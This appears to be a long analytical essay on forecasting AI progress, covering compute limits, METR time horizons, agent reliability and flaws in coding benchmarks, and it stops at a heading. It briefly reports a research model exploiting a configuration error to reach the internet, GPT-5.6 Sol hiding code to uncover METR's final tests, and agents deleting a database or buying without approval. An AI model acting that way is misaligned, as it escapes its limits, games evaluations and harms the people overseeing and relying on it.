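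Investors are already uneasy about AI spending. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend $1,163 billion in 2027, leaving them with negative cash flow of about $163 billion. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in a day after reporting slower advertising growth. Yet its cloud sales had more than doubled in a year, so the spending is bringing in revenue.

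Chips and power look less restrictive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that by 2030 chip production could support a training run with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, ten times what the present trend requires. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the largest system of 2030 will need about two million chips, between 1% and 27% of that year's production. The largest training runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power by then, while today's largest data centers are approaching one gigawatt. Such a site takes about two years to build, so construction for 2030 has to start by 2028.

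| Input | Recent growth per year | Limit | Time left at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of training runs | 1.4-fold | about nine months | until about 2027 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's share of world compute | 1.3- to 1.6-fold | all of it | three to five years |
| Capital spending | 1.7- to 1.8-fold | revenue and borrowing | two or three years without much faster economic growth |
| Chips and power for the largest run | enough for the present trend | factories, sites and electricity | probably until 2030, if investment lasts |

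The estimate for capital spending is the least certain, because it depends on what investors will tolerate. None of these figures covers the shortage of training data for robots, which more chips alone would not fix.

Reaching one of these limits would slow growth without stopping it. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would add chips every year, and each new generation would provide more computing power per dollar.

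### What a slowdown in compute would do to the horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link METR's time horizon to compute in three steps:

1. The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubles, a developer gets the same model with half the compute.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, and new ideas may get harder to find. Over time, the growth rate of efficiency becomes proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute.
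3. If training and experimental compute grow together, both causes of a longer horizon grow in proportion to total compute.

The result is

growth rate of horizon = c · growth rate of compute

where c is a constant that they estimate from past data. These are growth rates of logarithms, so halving a fivefold annual rate gives √5, or about 2.2-fold. A horizon that doubled every four months would then double every eight.

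Growing from a 12-hour horizon to one working month (167 hours) takes 3.8 doublings, or 15 months at the faster pace and 30 at the slower one. Reaching a working year (2,000 hours) takes about 30 months at the faster pace and 59 at the slower one. The slower pace delays the working-year horizon more because more doublings happen at that pace.

Whitfill and his co-authors combined the older seven-month trend with OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply slower compute growth after about 2028. With that slowdown, AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, they would reach it seven years later than if the trend continued.

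They also tested whether the horizon rises in a straight line with compute when both are on logarithmic scales. They used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models within each family differ in compute but were trained in much the same way. A single slope fit the 30 data points well (R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after correcting for how efficiently each model used its compute). The trend flattened slightly at the top, and if that flattening is real, the same slowdown delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

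The model fits 2024 poorly, however. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so under strict proportionality the horizon's doubling time should have stayed constant. Instead, it fell from about seven months to four. The ratio c must have changed, probably because developers found a better way to turn compute into ability. Forecasts still need to account for compute, but a new training method could partly offset a slowdown in its growth.

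### Reasoning training on top of base models

Reasoning training is the obvious candidate for that better way. According to Epoch AI, the ECI rises by 14 points a year, compared with only 6 for models without this training.

Reasoning training builds on a base model, as in Ge and colleagues' two-part model, whereas a jet engine replaces a propeller. So if reasoning training reached its ceiling, base models could continue to improve. If they improved by 6 points a year, the horizon would double about every ten months, using Epoch AI's rule of thumb of five points per doubling. METR's chart would bend, but growth would still be exponential. This is a rough guess, since companies may have neglected non-reasoning models in favor of the more successful reasoning ones.

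A new kind of training can also grow unusually fast at first simply because it starts small. While it uses 1% of a company's compute, the company can increase it tenfold without taking much from other uses. Once it uses half, it can't grow much faster than the company's total compute. It is hard to judge from outside how close reasoning training is to that point. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the relationship between compute and results remains largely unpublished for this kind of training.

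### AI that speeds up AI research

The next training method might come from AI systems themselves. This feedback doesn't necessarily produce exponential growth, because each discovery may make the next one harder. Cunningham and colleagues ask by what percentage the pace of improvement rises when the level already reached rises by 1%, with the number of researchers and chips held constant. If the answer is less than 1%, growth fades. If it is exactly 1%, growth is exponential. If it is more than 1%, growth keeps speeding up, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

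Feedback alone therefore produces steady exponential growth only if it is just strong enough to keep the growth rate from falling, but not so strong that the rate rises. Steady growth is more likely to come from growing inputs, with feedback adding to their effect.

To find out whether AI research can sustain its own growth, Cunningham and colleagues trace the effects of a one-point rise in ECI. Scores rise by about 6.5 points when compute, or algorithmic efficiency, grows 2.7-fold, so one more point takes an efficiency gain of roughly 15%. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that 15% more effort eventually yields 15% more efficiency. The feedback loop therefore sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%.

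Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per ECI point. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that the company's models made them four times as productive. The estimate spreads that gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, since a 9% gain compounded 16 times is about fourfold. Reaching the threshold over the same period would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

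At 9%, each extra point leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about 0.35, and so on. The total, including the first point, is a little under 2.5 points. Even on this generous figure, feedback would more than double the effect of an outside push but couldn't replace the push.

The fourfold gain is a generous figure because people at Anthropic were rating their own company's product, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported their own gains as 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and outsiders can't easily check either claim.

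But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the current value may be higher. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month. These figures measure how much researchers use the agents, not how much they discover with them, though companies rarely give scarce chips to tools that don't help.

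Even a loop above the threshold could stall. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each take half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls only to 55% of what it was, and it would fall only to 50% even if that part needed no compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to produce temporary growth spurts. They also think progress could accelerate in work that programs can check, such as code and mathematics, while other abilities improve more slowly.

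In a second feedback loop, better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The growth of inputs therefore depends partly on whether models keep getting more useful, and a disappointing generation could slow both input growth and model improvement.

### Trends that end by decision

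People can also stop a trend that could have continued. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October after a security overhaul, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

That pause lasted less than a month. If the horizon doubles every four months, a full month's delay leaves it 16% below trend, a gap too small for METR's measurements to detect. To end the trend, a pause would have to last much longer and include competitors, because the chart tracks the best model from any company.

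Opposition to data centers works more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local resistance stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and that the projects canceled over three years were worth $85 billion. The four largest spenders invested more than twice that amount in the third quarter of 2026 alone. So far the opposition is a nuisance to the industry, but a national law could change that quickly.

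### Knowing the causes or extending the line

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander prefers knowledge of a trend's causes to Lindy's law. For example, a good engineer could have calculated the top speed of a ramjet, and a good economist could have seen that no country had a reason to fund its successor, but neither fact could have been learned from earlier airspeed records. Considering causes also shows that AI spending can't grow by 70% a year through 2030 in an ordinary economy, however straight its trend line looks today.

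The best argument for extending a trend line is that past results include the effects of inventions nobody predicted. Forecasts that growth will stop because each known cause has a limit leave out the alternatives that engineers will look for once the old method fails. In 2003, someone who understood the physics of processors could have correctly predicted that clock speeds would stop rising and wrongly concluded that computing would stop getting cheaper. In early 2024, someone who knew how expensive base models were becoming could have made a similar mistake about AI.

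Experts can also misjudge whether a trend will continue. Rieber notes that clock speeds grew far less than the chip industry projected in its 2002 roadmap, whose contributors presumably understood processors very well.

Knowing the causes of growth helps most when forecasting a narrow quantity, such as the speed of one type of engine or the length of a training run, because no substitute can keep it growing. Extending the trend line works better for a broad quantity that many methods can improve, such as computations per dollar or the time horizon. For the next year or two, the two approaches mostly agree about AI, since companies have already committed the money and begun building the data centers. They diverge towards 2030, when continuing the trend would require either spending on a scale that no company has yet financed or methods that make the spending unnecessary. Anyone who extends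 the line that far should say which they expect.

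## Why succeeding half the time is far from dependable work

An agent with a 50% time horizon of ten hours fails about half of all ten-hour tasks, and few employers would delegate work to a system that fails that often. A longer horizon shows that an agent is more capable, meaning that it can do tasks it previously couldn't. To be dependable, it must also be reliable, meaning that it rarely fails over many repetitions in real use.

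Suppose two agents each complete 80% of a company's tasks, so their average scores are the same. The first always succeeds at 80 of the 100 kinds of task and always fails at the other 20. The second can do all 100 kinds but fails at each of them one time in five. The second is more capable, but the first is much easier to work with because the company soon learns which tasks not to give it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, split reliability into four parts, based on how engineers assess aircraft, cars and nuclear plants:

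- consistency, or whether the system behaves the same way when it repeats a task;
- robustness, or whether it copes with changed conditions, such as a reworded instruction or a tool that stops responding;
- predictability, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail;
- safety, or how much harm its failures do.

Standards in these older fields are far stricter than a 50% or even a 99% success rate. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

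### The constant-failure-rate model

The simplest way to get from a 50% horizon to higher success rates comes from the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a human would need. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

p = 2^(−t/H)

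where H is the 50% horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. With an H of one hour, the agent succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

A task would behave this way if it were a chain of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and the agent rarely recovered from mistakes. Under this model, an agent with a one-day horizon also can't produce two days of work just by working twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both days right.

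Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

t = H · log₂(1/p)

Since log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, the 80% horizon is about a third of H. The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of H, since log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. Raising the 99% horizon to 12 hours would require H to grow 69-fold, which takes 6.1 doublings. The table shows how long each horizon would take to reach today's 50% level.

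| Success rate | Share of H | Doublings needed | At a four-month doubling time | At seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1.6 | 7 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 2.7 | 11 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 | 2 years | 3.6 years |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 9.4 | 3.1 years | 5.5 years |

Beyond 99% reliability, each additional "nine" (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) divides the horizon by ten, and it takes about 3.3 more doublings to make up the difference. On this account, systems will do a task dependably a few years after they first succeed at it half the time, as long as the doublings continue.

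Under the model, halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every success rate, so all horizons should also grow at the same pace. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days at 50% success and 204 days at 80%. This agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because METR calculates both horizons from the same fitted curve.

### Testing the model on Claude Opus 4.5

On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. If its failure rate were constant, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes. A commenter on the forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives the ratio between the two horizons as 10.6, which puts the 80% horizon on METR's curve at about 27 minutes. For tasks of that length, the constant-rate model predicts 6% failures, but METR's curve gives 20%.

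Opus 4.5 is an extreme case, but other AI models also exceed the ratio of 3.1 between 50% and 80% horizons that the theoretical model predicts. The same commenter lists ratios between 3.5 and 6.8 for twelve OpenAI models, 7.1 for Grok 4 and 8.5 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The post's author found the list imprecise, but it roughly agrees with Kwa and colleagues, who report that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

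Noise probably explains much of what is unusual about Opus 4.5. The lower end of METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is 1 hour 49 minutes, at which the constant-rate model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. METR (2026) also found that a single slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each. With a shared slope, every model has the same ratio between its two horizons, so differences in this ratio between models may not mean much.

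Some of the gap between models' 50% and 80% horizons comes from a few failures on very easy tasks, which make METR's fitted curve shallower and lower the 80% horizon. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The gap can also arise because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 0.1% chance of failure per minute and the other half have a 5% chance. When the tasks take ten minutes, the agent succeeds at 99% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, or about 80% overall. When they take 57 minutes, it succeeds at 94% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, or about 50% overall. The 80% horizon is therefore about a sixth of the 50% horizon, even though each task has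 a constant failure rate.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper, but later changed his mind about the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, adopts a more flexible curve, which one can write as

p = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

This is the old model when k is 1, but with k below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, which is closer to 27 minutes but still too long. Ord writes that the model's results puzzle him.

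*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that Ord's new conclusion doesn't follow from these curves. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, could have produced any METR curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's curve easily meets that condition. Its result therefore counts against a single failure rate for all tasks, but doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through any one of them.

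### Are the published 80% horizons ten times too long?

Moss reanalysed METR's data and found that four different growth curves fit about equally well. Moss also claimed that METR's published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported about 15 minutes, while Moss estimated 0.8 minutes.

Moss's argument rests on two meanings of "80% success". The "typical" horizon is the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for its length, while the "marginal" horizon is based on a task picked at random. If an agent's success rates on three equally long tasks are 97%, 80% and 20%, it succeeds 80% of the time on the middle one but only 66% of the time on a random pick. Someone deciding whether to hand over work needs the marginal horizon, which is far shorter in Moss's model because difficulty varies so much. In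 that model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

A METR researcher replied that METR's method already comes closer to the marginal figure, because it fits one curve to the results on all tasks, easy and hard. Moss admitted describing the method wrongly, but still doubted that METR's figure matches either definition. A statistician who works with METR then reported that a similar model, built with the marginal definition, gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suggested that Moss's model treats poor estimates of human time as differences in difficulty. The human times for about 29% of the tasks are estimates, and a task estimated at one hour that really takes three will seem unusually hard for AI.

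The replies are convincing on the main point. METR's own checks also suggest that its 80% horizons are more likely too short than too long, because correcting for noise in the human times would raise them by perhaps 20%. But if two similar models can give such different results, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes is only a rough figure.

### Why there is no measured 99% horizon

The uncertainty is much greater at higher success rates. The table below extends three curves for Claude Opus 4.5. The first uses only the model's 50% horizon, and the other two pass through both the 50% and 80% points.

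| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 min | 44 min | 4 min |
| METR's logistic curve | 27 min | 7 min | 7 seconds |
| Ord's revised curve (k = 0.48) | 27 min | 6 min | 2.5 seconds |

The last two curves are almost identical at 90%, but one gives a 99% horizon nearly three times as long as the other. Ord cites a twentyfold difference between the two types of curve and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". The estimate of two years until the 99% horizon catches up is just as uncertain. With a k of 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of H, and catching up takes 10.2 doublings instead of 6.1, or three and a half years at the faster pace and six at the slower one.

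It is also implausible that an agent able to do hours of programming is dependable only on tasks of seven seconds. At that length, the curves reflect a handful of odd failures on easy tasks. According to METR, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than its entire suite of 228. The share of broken or unfair tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If it were 2%, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 98% of tasks, and its 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

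### One failure in a hundred, 300 times an hour

Reliability is easier to measure when a machine repeats one short job. Suppose a warehouse robot picks up 300 items an hour, or 2,400 in an eight-hour shift. At a 99% success rate, it fails 24 times per shift, or once every 20 minutes. To fail only once per shift on average, it needs a success rate of about 99.96%, which means cutting failures by a factor of 24. If engineers halved the failure rate every year, that would take about four and a half years.

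How much the 24 failures matter depends on who fixes them and how long each one takes. If the robot detects that it has dropped an item and picks it up again in ten seconds, it loses four minutes a shift. If a worker has to walk over and spend five minutes on each failure, the worker loses two hours a day.

A short demonstration is weak evidence of performance at this level. A robot with a true success rate of 97% has about a 5% chance of completing 100 picks in a row. To be 95% confident of no more than one failure per 2,400 picks, an engineer would need to see about 7,200 picks without a failure, or three full shifts. Even then, the result would apply only to items and lighting like those in the test.

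### Repeated runs of the same task

For software agents, the closest equivalent is to run the same task several times. τ-bench, a 2024 test in which an agent handles customer-service requests, measures how often an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts. GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt, but it completed only 25% of the tasks on all eight attempts.

That 25% is well below 61%, but if every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, the agent would pass all eight attempts only 2% of the time. So GPT-4o's failures must have been concentrated on certain tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian also found in METR's repeated runs.

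Zhao uses this concentration to examine how failures arise within a task. At a constant failure rate, success in both of two separate one-hour runs is as likely as success in one two-hour run. The horizon for four successes in four runs should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon, even if some tasks are harder than others. It should shrink by more than a factor of four if the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and by less if the rate rises.

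The actual factor in METR's data averages 2.3 to 2.4, according to a preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites. This suggests that the failure rate rises within a task, the reverse of Ord's revised view. Zhao's own tests found no clear case of a falling rate. They suggested a rising rate for all five leading models in METR's older data, but in the newer data that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed. The tests also assume that runs are independent and that a task's difficulty for AI increases in step with the time people need to do it. AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao reports checking it. It remains unclear how the failure rate changes within a task, but the clustering itself is hard to doubt.

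When an agent's failures cluster on particular tasks, a second attempt helps less. But clustering also makes the agent more like the first of the two at the start of this section, whose owner can learn which tasks to avoid. It is hard, though, for the owner to identify those tasks before something goes wrong.

### Is reliability rising as fast as average scores?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests a general assistant on web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors. The team ran every model on each task five times under identical conditions. They then reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats, and asked the agents to rate their confidence in each result.

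They conclude that reliability lags behind accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, their overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy climbed on both. The parts moved differently:

- Agents often failed tasks that they had solved on another attempt, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones.
- Nearly all models coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when an instruction was merely reworded.
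- Recent models' confidence matches their average success rate better. On GAIA, though, they are no better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest are worse.
- The newest models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary on the team's website, suggests that larger models are less consistent from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem.

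But the measure of consistency exaggerates the lag. For a task that an agent solves in a fraction p of its runs, the score is

(2p − 1)²

The formula gives 1 for five successes in five runs, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. It also gives 1 for five failures. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it four times out of five therefore drops from 1 to 0.36, although any user would prefer the newer agent. The researchers wanted a measure that doesn't depend on accuracy, and the formula makes sense for that purpose. But it means that a weak model can look consistent because it keeps failing, and that an improving model will look unreliable while its success rate is in the middle of the range.

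The finding also seems to conflict with METR's, in which 80% horizons grew as fast as 50% horizons. Under the constant-rate model, agents become more reliable on short tasks as their horizons lengthen. An agent whose 50% horizon grows from one hour to eight should go from 71% to 96% success on half-hour tasks. But rewording an instruction doesn't make a task longer or harder for a person, so the failures it causes may not decline in the same way. Two benchmarks with one harness each are too few to settle how general this is, but they are decent evidence that not every kind of reliability improves with the average.

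### People fail too

None of this shows that agents are less reliable than the people who would otherwise do the work. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks, so a 99% success rate on such tasks may be close to human performance. The professionals METR timed on its tasks also failed many of them.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares the reliability of AI models and people by finding the task length at which an AI model's success curve crosses METR's fitted curve for people. The 50% horizon was 98 minutes for people and 137 minutes for GPT-5. GPT-5 was more reliable up to the crossing point, at about four and a half hours. People did better on longer tasks because their success rate falls more slowly as task length increases.

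For Claude Opus 4.5, the crossing point came out at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The author warns against taking this figure literally, and the arithmetic shows why:

log(crossing point) = difference in intercepts / difference in slopes

Each intercept is the curve's height at a task length of one minute. The slopes were 0.40 for Opus 4.5 and 0.38 for people, so the formula divides by their difference, which is close to zero. If that difference were twice as large, the crossing point would fall to its square root, or about 670,000 minutes.

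The human curve is also doubtful. METR paid people to attempt the tasks but thinks they had too little incentive to finish the long ones, and many gave up for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Their fitted success rate on 16-hour tasks was 22%. If better-motivated people managed 50%, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 would drop from 800,000 years to 36 minutes. The post extrapolates the crossing points to predict that AI will overtake people at all task lengths between September 2026 and April 2027, depending on how good the people are, but results this unstable are a poor basis for dates. The comparison does give a reason to doubt that a 50% or 80% success rate is a good test of human-level work, because METR's own contractors would fail that test on long tasks.

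### What checking can fix

Many uses of AI don't need a dependable agent, because someone checks the result. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person an hour, and a reviewer catches nine out of ten failures without rejecting any good work. Out of 100 results, the reviewer accepts 80 good ones and 2 bad ones, so almost 98% of the accepted work is right. If each check takes ten minutes and the reviewer redoes the 18 rejected tasks by hand, the work takes an average of about 21 minutes per task instead of 60. With an agent that succeeds only half the time, the average would still fall to 37 minutes, but 9% of the accepted work would be wrong.

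These savings depend on the work being quick to check. If reviewing takes 45 minutes, the 80% agent saves only about four minutes per task. Programmers can often run a test and see within seconds whether code works, but a lawyer who has to verify every citation in a brief may do nearly as much work as before. METR also notes that some tasks need a success rate above 98% to be worth automating, especially when errors are serious and hard to spot.

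Rabanser and colleagues attribute the popularity of coding assistants, despite their mistakes, to the fact that people review their work. They would hold an agent that acts without review, such as one that issues refunds, to a much higher standard because its errors reach the customer directly. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a good assistant and still be unfit to work alone.

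Some mistakes also do their damage before anyone can review them. Rabanser and colleagues describe how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and how OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A check on deletions or payments is useful only if it comes before the agent acts, and an agent that must wait for approval at every such step is no longer working on its own.

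## When a higher benchmark score means more useful software

Programmers usually check an agent's code before they use it. Coding benchmarks replace that check with automated tests, which are easy to run and always apply the same standard. But code that nobody wants can still pass the tests. A score can also rise because the answers were in the model's training data, the testers changed the harness, or the model cheated.

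### Leaked answers and faulty tests

For two years the standard coding benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the project's code from before developers fixed the bug, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and everything else still works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark partly because models had trained on the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, and each could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts. For one problem, Gemini needed only the ID number to do this. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called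 "edit_only", which the bug report didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that the parameter came from its training on a later version of the software.

The other reason is faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required one way of writing the fix, such as a function name that a programmer could only guess. At least 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are therefore flawed. Epoch AI had earlier put the share at 5% to 10%.

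OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the audit, AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would therefore score 73% by the first count or 66% by the second. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the second.

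Some of those tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass, which the engineers thought was the main problem with 9.4% of the benchmark. Models may also have guessed what a strict test required, or remembered it, since OpenAI found some leaked answers in this benchmark too. But broken tasks make up at most 34% of the benchmark, so at least 23 points of the 57-point rise must come from sound tasks.

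### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, scores models by how few actions they need compared with people. In September 2026 it published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes:

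| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Best score | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | notes that it chooses to write | 62.7% | about $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | its hidden reasoning, plus a summary when the history gets long | 99.9% | about $19,000 |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra still scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning effort setting, "none". The harness therefore affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did.

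Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's score came from the standard harness while Astra's came from a different one, and admits that its own coverage made the same mistake. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain but about 37 points smaller than the reports implied.

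The standard harness does not necessarily give the truer score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports testing GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its objection to the official harness is fair because customers get these settings in its products. For choosing a model today, the relevant harness is the one the buyer would actually use, but measuring a trend requires the same harness for the earlier and later scores.

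### Cheating and the shortage of long tasks

The cheating that left METR without a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol included hiding code in intermediate submissions to reveal what the final tests would check. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
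| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The usual rule of counting cheating runs as failures could be too harsh, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting those runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR thinks that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so rewording them could change the measured horizon.

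Leaving the runs out left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and it had few such tasks to begin with. If a model solves three of the suite's five tasks that take 16 hours or more, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from 15% to 95%, so its time horizon could be well below 16 hours or far above it.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

METR (2026) tested how well automated scores match the judgment of maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into a project and have to work with the resulting code. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 fixes written by five AI models that were released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

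Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the automated scores on average. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or didn't solve the reported problem.

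The evidence is solid that automated scores greatly overstated how much of the code was acceptable, but a trend depends on whether that gap is growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the test score. The automated scores may therefore have been about right on the speed of improvement.

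The test also put the models at a disadvantage, because each had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets a reviewer's comments and tries again. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the style problems.

### Are developers faster?

Another way to measure usefulness is to time developers with and without AI. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI.

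Ten developers from the first trial took part again, and this time they needed 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers needed 4% less time, and that interval also includes zero. Taken at face value, these results suggest a modest benefit at most.

METR considers its estimates of the time AI saves developers unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who did join held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. If such tasks never enter the trial, the average misses the largest savings. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

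Surveys don't have this problem, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In METR's May 2026 survey, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Looking back, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when participants in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. The survey and the trial covered different people, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

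### Twice as many pull requests at one company

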